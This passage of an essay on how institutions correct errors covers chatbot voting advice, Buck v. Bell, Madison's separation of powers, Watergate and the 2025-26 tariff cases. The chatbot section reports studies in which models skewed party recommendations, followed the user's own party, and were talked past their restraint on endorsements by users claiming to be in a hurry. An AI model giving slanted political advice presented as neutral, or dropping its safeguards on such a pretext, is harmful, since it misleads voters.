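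fit = −(sum over the issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|),

using experts' ratings of the parties' positions. A perfect match scores zero.

For just over half the voters, Gemini chose a party that fitted them better than the one they had voted for. Its choice fitted about 12% worse, and most of the rest had already voted for the party it chose. The improvement was 43% larger for the least politically interested voters than for the most interested, so the least informed would have gained the most. The test covered only three issues, and people vote for many other reasons, such as trust in a candidate.

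Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters. A simple best-fit calculation from the same expert ratings gave about 20%, and about 15% had voted for the party. Gemini almost never recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Its errors mostly sent voters to the wrong party on the correct side of politics, left or right. If one voter in ten followed such advice, the AfD would get about one percentage point more than if those voters followed the expert ratings.

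Better matching also does not correct value failures. A voter who dislikes foreigners still ends up with a party that dislikes them, perhaps more reliably than before. These tools reduce factual errors about what parties stand for but take the voter's values as given.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had found a similar distortion a year earlier, before the general election of October 2025. In *AP warns* (2025), it reports comparing four chatbots with two established Dutch voting-advice websites. The chatbots' top choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Polls gave the two blocs together just over a third of the vote, according to Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*.

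A chatbot's recommendations don't have to match the polls, because people don't always vote for the party that suits them best. Stronger evidence of error comes from the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), which reports that the chatbots hardly ever recommended some parties, including the Christian democratic CDA, even to voters whose views matched those parties' positions perfectly. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports a split of 30% and 25% between the two favoured blocs, so most left-wing and right-wing voters probably got the same answer as others on their side.

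*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of convergence. Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during Japan's February 2026 election. When a profile had left-wing views, all five models leaned heavily towards recommending the Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions on those issues. For example, opposing a change to the constitution raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Later tests on four stronger models, including one from Anthropic, showed the same pattern.

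Miyazaki and Hall trace this to what the models can read online. Japan's major news organisations block AI companies' software from their sites, while the Communist Party publishes its newspaper openly, and models often classified it as independent journalism. Models from rival companies thus relied on the same party's publicity, a common-mode failure. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the evidence is mostly about which pages the models linked to, and Gemini showed links in only 0.1% of its answers.

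During the American midterms of November 2026, companies mostly tried to keep chatbots from endorsing candidates. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test by Princeton University researchers in which 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same questions through their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. A week after the vote, the researchers asked 167 people to repeat the test with questions in the past tense, such as whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that 34 of 616 answers named a candidate, mostly Democrats. Either the passing of the election or the change of tense could account for the difference.

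Longer conversations weakened the restraint far more. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* describes a Yale University study in which about 2,500 regular chatbot users talked to four chatbots in their own way, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Anthropic's Claude in 40%. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), journalists posing as voters got past most refusals by saying they were in a hurry, and four of five chatbots then listed candidates to suit the voter.

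When researchers forced a choice, the models leaned in opposite directions. The design studio Convovo required them to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, using the companies' developer interfaces, which lack some of the consumer apps' restrictions. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, xAI's Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%. Biases like these would cancel out across the country only if equal numbers of voters followed each model, and individual voters would still get one party's answer presented as neutral advice.

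Nobody has shown that chatbot advice changed an election. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots instructed to persuade switched the voting intentions of about one in 25 American participants, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. If the American rate applied to everyone who consults a chatbot, between 0.3% and 1.6% of adults would switch, depending on the estimate of usage. This is probably too high, since most chatbots aren't instructed to persuade and not all the switches would go one way. Still, a bias of about this size can lead an electorate with few informed voters to make the wrong choice.

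Chatbots can also tell people what they already think. The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party when its memory of past conversations was switched on. On a seven-point scale, answers with memory were at least one point closer to that party in 19% of cases and at least one point further away in 14%. Some of this shift may reflect the biases of the two other AI models that rated the answers. But advice that follows the user's party can do little to correct the beliefs Caplan worries about, which voters hold because they enjoy them.

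## Buck v. Bell: four stages of review that shared one belief

A voter can hold a comforting belief for decades without having to defend it, but someone who wins in court on a bad argument faces an opponent who has a strong incentive to attack it and can appeal to a higher court.

### How appeals find mistakes

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives an influential economic account of appeals. People who lose a case often know whether the court made a mistake, and letting them start the appeal uses that knowledge. The higher court then reconsiders only the cases in which a mistake is fairly likely.

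Suppose trial courts decide 100 of every 1,000 cases wrongly, and that 60% of the people who wrongly lose file an appeal, compared with 10% of those who rightly lose. The appeal court then hears 150 cases, 60 of them wrongly decided. If it reverses 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, it fixes 48 errors and makes four or five new ones, so about 57 remain. If it reheard all 1,000 cases with the same accuracy, it would fix 80 errors and make 45, leaving 65. Letting litigants choose whether to appeal therefore leaves fewer errors, and the court hears less than a sixth as many cases.

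The prospect of an appeal may also improve the first decision. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argues that adjudicators who expect an appeal will avoid straying far from what is socially desirable, so the appeal often never has to happen. But a judge who trusts the higher court to catch mistakes might take less care. Litigants' interests can also differ from society's. For example, a reversal might make new law, which may not matter to the person paying for the appeal (Shavell, 2010).

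American appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, but they normally overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when these are clearly wrong, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. In the year to September 2025, federal appeal courts reversed 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits (U.S. Courts, 2025). The rate was 11.5% in ordinary private civil cases and between 4% and 5% in prisoners' petitions. These figures understate how often the courts found an error, since the official table counts a decision reversed in part as affirmed. They also don't measure how many errors went uncorrected because appeal courts deferred to trial judges.

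The Supreme Court reverses far more often. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* reports a reversal rate of 74.6% for the term that began in October 2024, but the justices choose their cases and may prefer those in which the lower court's decision looks wrong. They also hear very few cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) counts 68 argued cases in each of two recent terms, while the federal appeal courts decided more than 24,000 appeals on the merits in a year.

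By these standards, Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state of Virginia wanted to sterilise, had an unusually thorough review. A board and three courts considered her case between 1924 and 1927, and all of them approved the operation.

### The lawsuit that led to the law

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Its supporters believed that poverty, crime and low intelligence were largely inherited. One of them, Dr Albert Priddy, ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, a state institution near Lynchburg. Officials used "feebleminded" for people of low intelligence, but also for women whose behaviour they disapproved of.

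Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, reconstructed the events from private letters and the institution's minutes. In 1916 Priddy began sterilising women under a law that allowed the Colony to give whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" it thought proper. Irving Whitehead, a lawyer on the Colony's three-member board, recommended the first operations.

That autumn, while George Mallory was away working at a sawmill, Richmond police arrested his wife Willie and took eight of their children. The Colony sterilised Willie and a daughter, Jessie, and kept another daughter, Nannie, who was fourteen. Mallory wrote to Priddy to demand her release, saying "I am a humanbeen as well as you are", and Priddy threatened to have him arrested. Mallory then went to court, and judges freed Nannie and the younger children because officials had not followed the required procedure. A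 jury rejected Willie's claim for damages, accepting Priddy's defence that the operation was medically necessary, but the judge reportedly warned Priddy to stop sterilising patients until the law changed.

Shavell's mechanism worked, at least partly, in the Mallorys' case. The family knew what the officials had done wrong, and their lawyers were trying to win. Priddy responded by looking for a law that would protect him from similar lawsuits.

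Priddy's first bill got one vote. A fellow superintendent recalled that the legislators had laughed at it and said, "They might get all of us." But by 1923 the state was short of money, and the governor and the state hospital board wanted to release patients who could support themselves, on condition that they had no children. Priddy asked his friend Aubrey Strode, a former state senator, to draft a new bill. It passed in March 1924 with two votes against.

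The legislators could have asked whether feeblemindedness was inherited, or whether saving money justified operating on people against their will. The 1924 act covered only inmates of state institutions, so it did not threaten the legislators themselves. Strode knew that courts in other states had struck down sterilisation laws, partly for lacking procedural safeguards, so his draft gave patients notice, a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal. He told the Colony's board that these safeguards made the risk of a procedural challenge negligible.

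### The Colony's board

Carrie Buck was eighteen when Priddy asked the board for permission to sterilise her. Earlier that year a Charlottesville court had declared her feebleminded at the request of her foster parents, the Dobbses, who wanted her out of the house because she was pregnant and unmarried. Buck said that Mrs Dobbs's nephew had raped her.

The board was well placed to catch a factual error, since Carrie lived in its institution and its members could have asked for her school reports. But that institution wanted the operation, and the board had already agreed to Priddy's suggestion of a test case and told him to hire Strode. The state paid a guardian, Robert Shelton, to represent Carrie, and he later represented as many as twenty-five patients at one sitting. When Strode asked Carrie whether she had anything to say, she answered that it was up to her people.

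The board then told Shelton to find a competent lawyer for her appeal. He chose Whitehead.

### The county court

Of the three courts, only the county court could hear new evidence. At the trial in November 1924, Strode called witnesses from the area where Carrie had grown up, but seven of the eleven people who testified had never met her or would not offer an opinion about her mind. A social worker said that Carrie's baby, then seven months old, was "not quite normal".

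Strode also produced an expert, Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office in New York, who had never examined Carrie. Laughlin's *Analysis of the Hereditary Nature of Carrie Buck* begins by "granting the truth" of facts that Priddy had supplied, including that her family belonged to a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class". Laughlin concluded from these facts that her supposed defects were inherited. He argued that her environment could not be to blame, because the Dobbses had taken her from her mother at age four and given her a better home.

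Whitehead called no witnesses. Lombardo found that Whitehead could easily have shown that Carrie had reached the sixth grade after five years at school and that a teacher had written "very good" of her conduct and lessons. Whitehead could also have shown that she sang in church choirs, that her parents were married when she was born, and that the Dobbses had contradicted themselves about her symptoms. Judge Bennett Gordon ruled for the Colony.

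Whitehead grew up on the farm next to Strode's, and the two were lifelong friends. A building at the Colony bore his name, and six days before the trial Strode recommended him for a government job. While he was supposedly fighting the Colony on Carrie's behalf, it paid him more than $1,000 in fees. In December 1925 he and Strode appeared together before the Colony's board and advised that the case was "in admirable shape" for the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead lost the case intentionally.

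Intentions are hard to prove, and Whitehead did argue in his brief to the Supreme Court that the state might simply want to get rid of citizens it considered undesirable. But a lawyer who tells the other side that the case is going well for them is no longer representing his client, whatever he intends. Shavell's account assumes that the losing party appeals because she has reason to think the court was wrong, but here the winning side arranged the appeal. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, considers whether judges should infer anything from the fact that someone has appealed. In Carrie's case that inference would have misled them, because the appeal did not reflect a real dispute.

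### The two higher courts

Virginia law required its Supreme Court of Appeals to decide on the record of the county trial. According to DocsTeach's *Opinion of Judge Jesse F. West from the Supreme Court of Appeals*, the court considered claims of due process, equal protection and cruel and unusual punishment. It could have stopped the operation by following courts elsewhere that had struck down such laws on constitutional grounds. But nothing in the record contradicted Priddy's account, and Strode's brief ran to 44 pages while Whitehead's barely filled eight. The court upheld the order in November 1925.

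The United States Supreme Court could decide the constitutional questions afresh, and in May 1927 it upheld the law by eight votes to one. Holmes wrote the opinion, which Encyclopedia Virginia reprints in *Buck v. Bell (May 2, 1927)*. Four years earlier, in *Moore v. Dempsey*, he had looked past a trial's usual procedure to the mob influence behind it, but in *Buck* he treated the procedure as proof that Carrie's rights had been "most carefully considered". He wrote that, given what the legislature had declared and the trial court had found, the justices could not say that the grounds for sterilisation did not exist.

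Holmes's best-known sentence is "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Even Priddy had not called any of the three an imbecile. He had called Carrie and her mother morons, which was a higher category. Whitehead did challenge the law for covering only people in institutions, an argument that had succeeded in other states, but Holmes dismissed it as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments." Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons, so he left later courts no opposing argument to take up.

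Whitehead first questioned the science in a petition for rehearing, after the decision had caused a protest. The Court denied the petition in October 1927, and a surgeon sterilised Carrie Buck nine days later.

### One source, one belief

If four reviewers each wrongly approve 30% of unjust orders, and their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than 1% of unjust orders get past all four. If a shared belief makes each of them 95% likely to approve an unjust order, about 81% get through. The four stages in Carrie Buck's case were closer to the second scenario.

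The four stages of review relied on information from the same few people. Priddy supplied the facts to Laughlin, who presented them to the court as expert opinion. Laughlin's 1922 book had also given Strode language for the statute and the analogy with compulsory vaccination that Holmes relied on. A judge might have been reassured that the law, the evidence and the precedent all fitted together, although Laughlin had contributed to all three. The higher courts made this worse by deferring to the trial court on the facts, which nobody had contested at trial.

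The other reason is that most of the people involved thought it acceptable to sterilise someone like Carrie against her will. Newspapers praised the decision, and Chief Justice William Howard Taft admired Holmes's opinion. Lombardo disputes the usual view that public enthusiasm for eugenics decided the case. He argues that the theory was not generally accepted in Virginia, and that three friends used it to make their own prejudices respectable. The failed first bill and the rulings in other states support his argument. His account explains well how the case reached Washington with such a one-sided record, but not why eight justices with no known ties to the Colony approved it so readily.

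A better lawyer would probably have saved Carrie, but he might not have overturned the law, because Holmes's argument did not depend on her intelligence or her school reports. Holmes reasoned that if the state may demand the lives of its best citizens in war, it may demand a lesser sacrifice from those who "sap the strength of the State". Judged by whether the missing fact would have changed the verdict, the decision about Carrie was largely a factual error, while the decision about the law was largely a value failure.

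Even many critics of sterilisation objected only to the evidence for it. In 1929 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned against allowing "moral reprobations to masquerade in the guise of science", but he did not rule out wider sterilisation laws once scientists knew more. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* reports that many scientists already doubted the supposed link between heredity and crime. Pope Pius XI objected on moral grounds in 1930, and historians usually attribute Butler's dissent to his Catholicism. If they are right, the only justice who voted against the law did so because his moral views came from a different source than his colleagues' views.

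### How the practice ended

American states sterilised 8,515 people in the two decades before the ruling and almost 28,000 in the decade after it, more than six times as many per year. Virginia sterilised about 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972. Nationally, Lombardo gives a total of 60,000, while Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* gives almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California.

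In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders, but Virginia's law survived because it did not treat sterilisation as a punishment. Germany's sterilisation law, like Virginia's, had drawn on Laughlin's model statute, and at Nuremberg several Nazi defendants cited *Buck v. Bell* in their defence. Geneticists also moved away from the idea that feeblemindedness is inherited through a single gene. Virginia nevertheless kept sterilising people for 30 years after *Skinner*.

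The operations stopped in 1972, and the legislature repealed the act in 1974. The replacement law still allowed the sterilisation of people with hereditary mental illness until the legislature removed that provision in 1981. That year a federal court heard *Poe v. Lynchburg*, a suit on behalf of people the Colony had sterilised. The court declined to reconsider whether the old law was constitutional, because the Supreme Court had upheld it. The 1985 settlement provided a publicity campaign and a telephone line for former patients, some of whom had never learned what the surgeons had done to them. It did not pay for reversal surgery. Governor Mark Warner apologised in 2002.

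The courts produced *Skinner*, which did not cover people like Carrie, and a settlement for people already sterilised. The legislature repealed the law and a governor apologised for it. The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*. Respect for precedent usually saves judges from repeating work, but it also passes on their mistakes, and by 1981 the ruling was itself a reason for a lower court not to reconsider the issue.

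Defenders of institutions could fairly reply that Virginia did correct itself. Other branches of government can repeal laws that courts uphold. A later generation is in some ways the best available reviewer of a prejudice that nearly everyone shares, because its members learned their values in different circumstances. The people who repealed Virginia's law, for example, had grown up knowing what Nazi Germany had done.

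Nobody was required to review the act again after the ruling, and it was not repealed for another 47 years. At Virginia's average rate, each year of delay meant roughly 180 more sterilizations. A sunset clause would have made the legislature vote on the act at intervals, though it might well have renewed it in the 1930s and 1940s.

A delay matters more when the harm is irreversible. A country can refund a bad tax, but repeal could not give Carrie Buck the children she might have had. Her only child, Vivian, made the school honour roll and died at eight. Carrie died in a state nursing home in 1983, two years before the settlement and nineteen before the apology.

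## Separation of powers: Watergate and the 2025-26 tariff cases

None of the four bodies that approved Carrie Buck's sterilisation would have gained anything by refusing. James Madison had considered this problem in 1788, while trying to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. He wanted a government in which officials who resisted each other's abuses would also serve their own ambition, because he did not count on them to resist out of virtue.

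### Madison's argument

In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison argues that the legislature, the executive and the courts should each have a will of their own, so the members of one should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. He makes an exception for judges, partly because a judge who serves for life soon stops depending on whoever appointed him. He adds that officials whose salaries depend on another department are independent in name only.

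Besides making officials independent, Madison wants to give each department the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the others. He writes that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator whose own standing depends on the Senate's will defend the Senate against the president for selfish reasons. Madison still considers elections the main control on government and these devices an extra precaution. He also expects the legislature to be the strongest department in a republic, so he splits it into two chambers and supports a veto for the weaker executive.

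Voting relies on most members being right, and redundancy relies on at least one component still working. Madison's separation of powers can work even if selfish people run every department. The departments do different jobs, and one department's gain in power is often another's loss, so ambition can give their leaders a reason to check the others.

The separation of powers directly protects the powers of offices, and protects ordinary people only as a side effect. Virginia's sterilisation law took no power from the courts or the legislature, so no official's ambition was at stake in reviewing it. Madison hoped that a large country would contain too many competing interests for a majority to unite easily against a minority, but the country's size did not help the inmates of Virginia's institutions.

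For one department to stop another, at least five conditions must hold. Members of the checking department must owe their jobs to someone other than the official they are checking, and must gain by resisting him. They must be able to find out what he did. They must have a power to block it that they can use in practice, and he must obey when they use it.

If each of these five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a single checker would succeed only 33% of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). With three independent checkers, such as two chambers and a court, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. But if the president's party controls both chambers, their members may have no reason to resist him. Both chambers would then fail for the same reason, which is called a common-mode failure, and the chance of success would fall to the court's 33%.

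### Watergate

In June 1972, police arrested five men who had broken into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex in Washington. They were working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. Six days later, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to ask the FBI to limit its investigation. He won 49 states that November. He hid the plan for two years, which suggests he knew how others would judge it.

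The same voters gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, so the people checking Nixon had their own source of power and a reason to use it. In February 1973, the Senate voted 77–0 to set up a committee of inquiry with four Democrats and three Republicans.

Information was harder to get. The case against Nixon rested largely on the word of his former counsel, John Dean, until another former aide told the committee in July that the White House had a secret taping system. The committee sued for the tapes, which existed only because Nixon had chosen to record himself, and lost because an appeals court thought it had not shown a strong enough need for them. A Senate inquiry with strong motives to resist the president therefore could not get the decisive evidence itself.

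The special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, was also seeking the tapes, but he worked in the executive branch and so lacked independence. In October 1973, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, next in line, carried out the order, believing the president had the legal right to give it. In Milgram's experiment, seeing two people refuse led most participants to refuse too, but Bork went ahead after two colleagues had refused.

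The dismissal caused a public outcry, and members of the House of Representatives introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. He gave up the tapes Cox had wanted and accepted a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Under new rules, he could not dismiss Jaworski without the agreement of leading members of Congress. Political pressure thus gave the new prosecutor the independence that the original arrangement lacked.

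Jaworski demanded more tapes. On 24 July 1974, in *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that Nixon had to hand them over. Nixon had appointed three of the eight justices. A fourth appointee, William Rehnquist, took no part because he had worked in Nixon's Justice Department. The Court accepted that presidents may keep some conversations confidential, but held that a general claim of confidentiality had to give way to the needs of a criminal trial.

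The Court had no way to force Nixon to obey, and his lawyer had avoided promising that he would. But Nixon announced on the day of the ruling that he would comply. The House Judiciary Committee was about to vote on impeachment, and defying a unanimous court would have strengthened the case against him. Between 27 and 30 July, the committee approved articles of impeachment for obstruction of justice (27–11), abuse of power (28–10) and defying its subpoenas (21–17). Six of its 17 Republicans voted for the first article, seven for the second and two for the third.

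On 5 August, Nixon released the recording in which he approved the CIA plan. The committee Republicans who had voted against every article now said they would vote to impeach him. Two days later, Senator Barry Goldwater and two other senior Republicans told Nixon that he had fewer than twenty supporters in the Senate, where he needed 34 to survive a trial. He resigned on 9 August.

Madison's theory explains why the Democrats pursued Nixon so keenly, but they held fewer than 60 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds needed to remove him. Ambition may also partly explain why some Republicans abandoned him, since they may have been worried about the November elections. It is a worse explanation for Richardson, who lost his job by refusing to fire the special prosecutor. Watergate is also famous because the checks worked, so it provides little evidence about how often they work. Other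 presidents may have got away with something similar because they kept no recordings, and nobody knows how many.

### The emergency tariffs of 2025

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" or prohibit imports. No president had used it to impose tariffs until February 2025, when Donald Trump, citing illegal drugs, imposed them on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared the trade deficit an emergency and put a tariff of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) records that the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% within days.

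Trump's tariffs were less clearly a value failure than Watergate. Trump acted openly, and four appeals judges and three Supreme Court justices later agreed with his reading of the law. Madison's checks let officials resist an overreaching president whether or not he is sincere.

The lawsuits concerned Congress's powers, but importers and states brought them. Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, and two other small businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington. Both courts ruled against the president in May 2025. The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, upheld the trade court's ruling in August, with four judges dissenting.

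On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government could not name any law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of shares but cannot tax it. The Court threw out the district court's decision only because the case belonged in the trade court.

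The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the lower courts had paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force for almost nine months after the president first lost. Customs collected about $166 billion in all from more than 330,000 importers, according to Skadden's *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court's IEEPA Ruling* (2026). Unlike Watergate, where the difficulty was finding out what had happened, the tariffs were public from the start and the difficulty was stopping them.

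### Why Congress did not stop the tariffs

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's approval. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress may not cancel executive decisions in this way. Since then, a resolution to end an emergency has needed the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

In October 2025, the Senate voted to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada and Brazil and the global tariffs, with four or five Republicans joining the Democrats each time. Republican leaders in the House had adopted rules that kept members from forcing a vote. The House later voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour, nine days before the Supreme Court ruled. That was about 70 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

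Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in his concurring opinion, excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that presidents will veto attempts to take power back, so that power will gather permanently in their hands. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes the same problem. In a full House, 218 votes can give the president a power, but it takes 290 to retrieve it over his veto. In the Senate, the numbers are 51 and 67. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues, however, that Congress has other tools even against a veto, such as refusing money for something the president wants, although that requires a majority willing to face the consequences.

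Many members of Congress may not want the power back. Nathaniel Halvorson, a former American trade official, suggests in News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) that every decision on trade hurts somebody, so Congress is willing to let presidents make the hard ones. A member whose ambition is to be re-elected may have reason to hand over power to avoid blame, whereas Madison assumed that ambitious officials would hold on to it.

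### What happened after the ruling

Trump ended the emergency tariffs by executive order, but the government did not start refunding the duties. In early March, a customs official told the trade court that his agency had issued no refunds and was still charging the duties when it calculated final bills for past imports. Judge Richard Eaton ordered the agency to stop charging them and to recalculate bills that were not yet final.

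National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026) reports that by late October customs had validated refunds worth nearly $138 billion, about 83% of the total, though validation does not mean the refunds have been paid. The government was willing to obey orders won by individual importers, but it appealed the requirement to reopen final bills for importers that had not sued. The refunds go to whoever paid the duty and do not directly compensate customers who paid higher prices.

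The administration also rebuilt the tariffs under other laws. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026) and Mondaq's *Canada Trade* (2026) describe most of the replacements.

| Legal basis | Tariff | Limits in the law | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | 10% worldwide, from February 2026 | At most 15%, for 150 days | The trade court ruled against it in May, but an appeal court paused that ruling; expired in July |
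| Section 301, same act | 10–12.5% on 60 countries over forced labour, from July | Requires an investigation; four years, renewable | Under challenge in the trade court |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | 50% on some Canadian goods, from August | At most 50% | Announced in July, the first use of this power |
| Section 301 again | Up to 20% on 14 trading partners over excess factory capacity | Requires an investigation; four years, renewable | Proposed on 25 November; hearings still to come |

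The ruling therefore blocked one method of imposing tariffs without changing the president's aim, but it still had an effect. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April. The main replacement tariffs require investigations and public hearings, so the president can no longer raise a country's rate from 84% to 125% overnight, as he did with China.

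### Rivalry between parties

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Madison's theory is out of date. The framers did not expect national parties. Members of Congress now owe their careers largely to a party and gain little by defending Congress against a president who leads that party. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* (2007) summarises Pildes's view that competition between parties, rather than between branches, drives American government. On this account, Congress checks the president when the opposing party controls at least one chamber.

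Both cases fit fairly well with the view that Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls it. A Democratic Congress investigated Nixon, while a Republican Congress left Trump's tariffs in place. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) objects that party opposition is a poor substitute for what Madison wanted, because members who defend Congress only against the other party's presidents are not defending it as an institution.

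The theory works less well for courts. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, written during Trump's first term, expressed doubt that the conservative justices he appointed would ever challenge him. Two of his three appointees, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, voted against him in the tariff case, and all three Nixon appointees who took part in *United States v. Nixon* voted against Nixon. Judges who serve for life no longer depend on the president who chose them, much as Madison predicted.

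The Supreme Court's vote still partly followed party lines. All three Democratic appointees opposed the tariffs, and the six Republican appointees split evenly. Gorsuch complained that his liberal colleagues had read vague laws generously when Joe Biden's administration wanted to require vaccinations or cancel student debt. He also noted that the dissenters had earlier supported the major questions doctrine, which requires an administration claiming a vast new power to show that Congress clearly granted it. Both groups gave legal reasons for treating the tariffs differently. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine to Trump as they had to Biden, and their votes decided the case because the other six justices split three to three.

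Levinson and Pildes could answer that a few independent judges offer little protection if Congress sides with the president. Their theory will soon be tested, because the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. It predicts that Congress will investigate the tariffs much more aggressively starting in January. The new majorities are still far too small to override a veto.

### Law and politics

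Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legal checks would restrain presidents much, even with better incentives. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world because crises move faster than legislatures and judges can, and laws written in advance leave wide discretion. They think politics restrains presidents instead, through elections, public opinion and the need to be believed. Samples, in *After The Rule Of Law*, notes that their president "is not really unbound" for this reason.

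The tariffs support the first half of their argument. The president kept collecting them for months after he first lost in court, and replaced them within days of his final loss. The second half looks weaker. According to News India Times, the tariffs were broadly unpopular and helped the Democrats win the midterm elections, yet the administration proposed a new round three weeks later. A second-term president cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. Public opinion may still have influenced the details, since the new proposal exempts food that cannot be grown in the United States.

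The financial crisis of 2008 offers evidence for both sides. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's book, recalls that the Federal Reserve made an emergency loan of $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The Fed did not need a vote in Congress, which is what Posner and Vermeule would expect in a crisis. But the administration needed a law to get $700 billion to rescue the banks, and the House rejected the first version.

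Watergate is perhaps the best reply, because the legal and political checks depended on each other. Nixon had political reasons to obey the Supreme Court, since impeachment was days away. But his party abandoned him over a recording that he released only after the Court ordered him to hand it over.

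## Whether institutions change values or only behaviour

The tariff ruling left the president's aim unchanged, but people often hope that courts, schools and elections will make citizens fairer as well as stop them from acting unfairly.

### Blocking, filtering and changing a motive

A landlord may turn away Black applicants because he dislikes Black people. A court can block this by ordering him to accept someone he refused. A housing office can keep his motive out of the decision by choosing the tenant itself from applications that don't show race. Both are constraints because they leave his dislike of Black people unchanged. Correction would mean that he stops disliking them, perhaps after years of living beside tenants he would never have chosen.

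In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that a society need not count every preference its members have, and that public debate already filters out some of the worst ones. A politician who wants a law out of greed or spite has to defend it with reasons others could accept, and some laws have no such defence. Hiding authors' names from reviewers is a more mechanical filter. Filtering may also lead to correction, because a politician who keeps giving fair reasons in public can come to believe them. Jon Elster, another political theorist, called this the civilising force of hypocrisy.

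One way to tell whether an institution has changed someone's values or only their behaviour is to see whether the behaviour lasts once the institution is gone. If a landlord goes back to turning away Black applicants when a fair housing law lapses, the law only constrained him. If he keeps accepting them, his motive may have changed, but he may also be acting out of habit or expecting the law to return.

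A constraint can also make people's motives worse. If a share m of people are tempted to do something wrong and an institution stops a share c of them, then m(1 − c) of people do it while the institution operates and m do it after it ends. For example, if 20% are tempted and the institution stops half of them, 10% do it. If the institution also doubles the share tempted to 40%, then 20% do it while the institution lasts, the same as with no institution, and 40% do it afterwards.

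### Kant's nation of devils

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them would live in a state of war, and that promises mean little without someone to enforce them. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to make people afraid to break the peace, which does not require making them kinder. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as the devils were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that restrain the others but would secretly like to exempt himself. The right constitution makes their selfish wishes check one another, so they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions. Madison's plan for self-interested officials relies on much the same idea.

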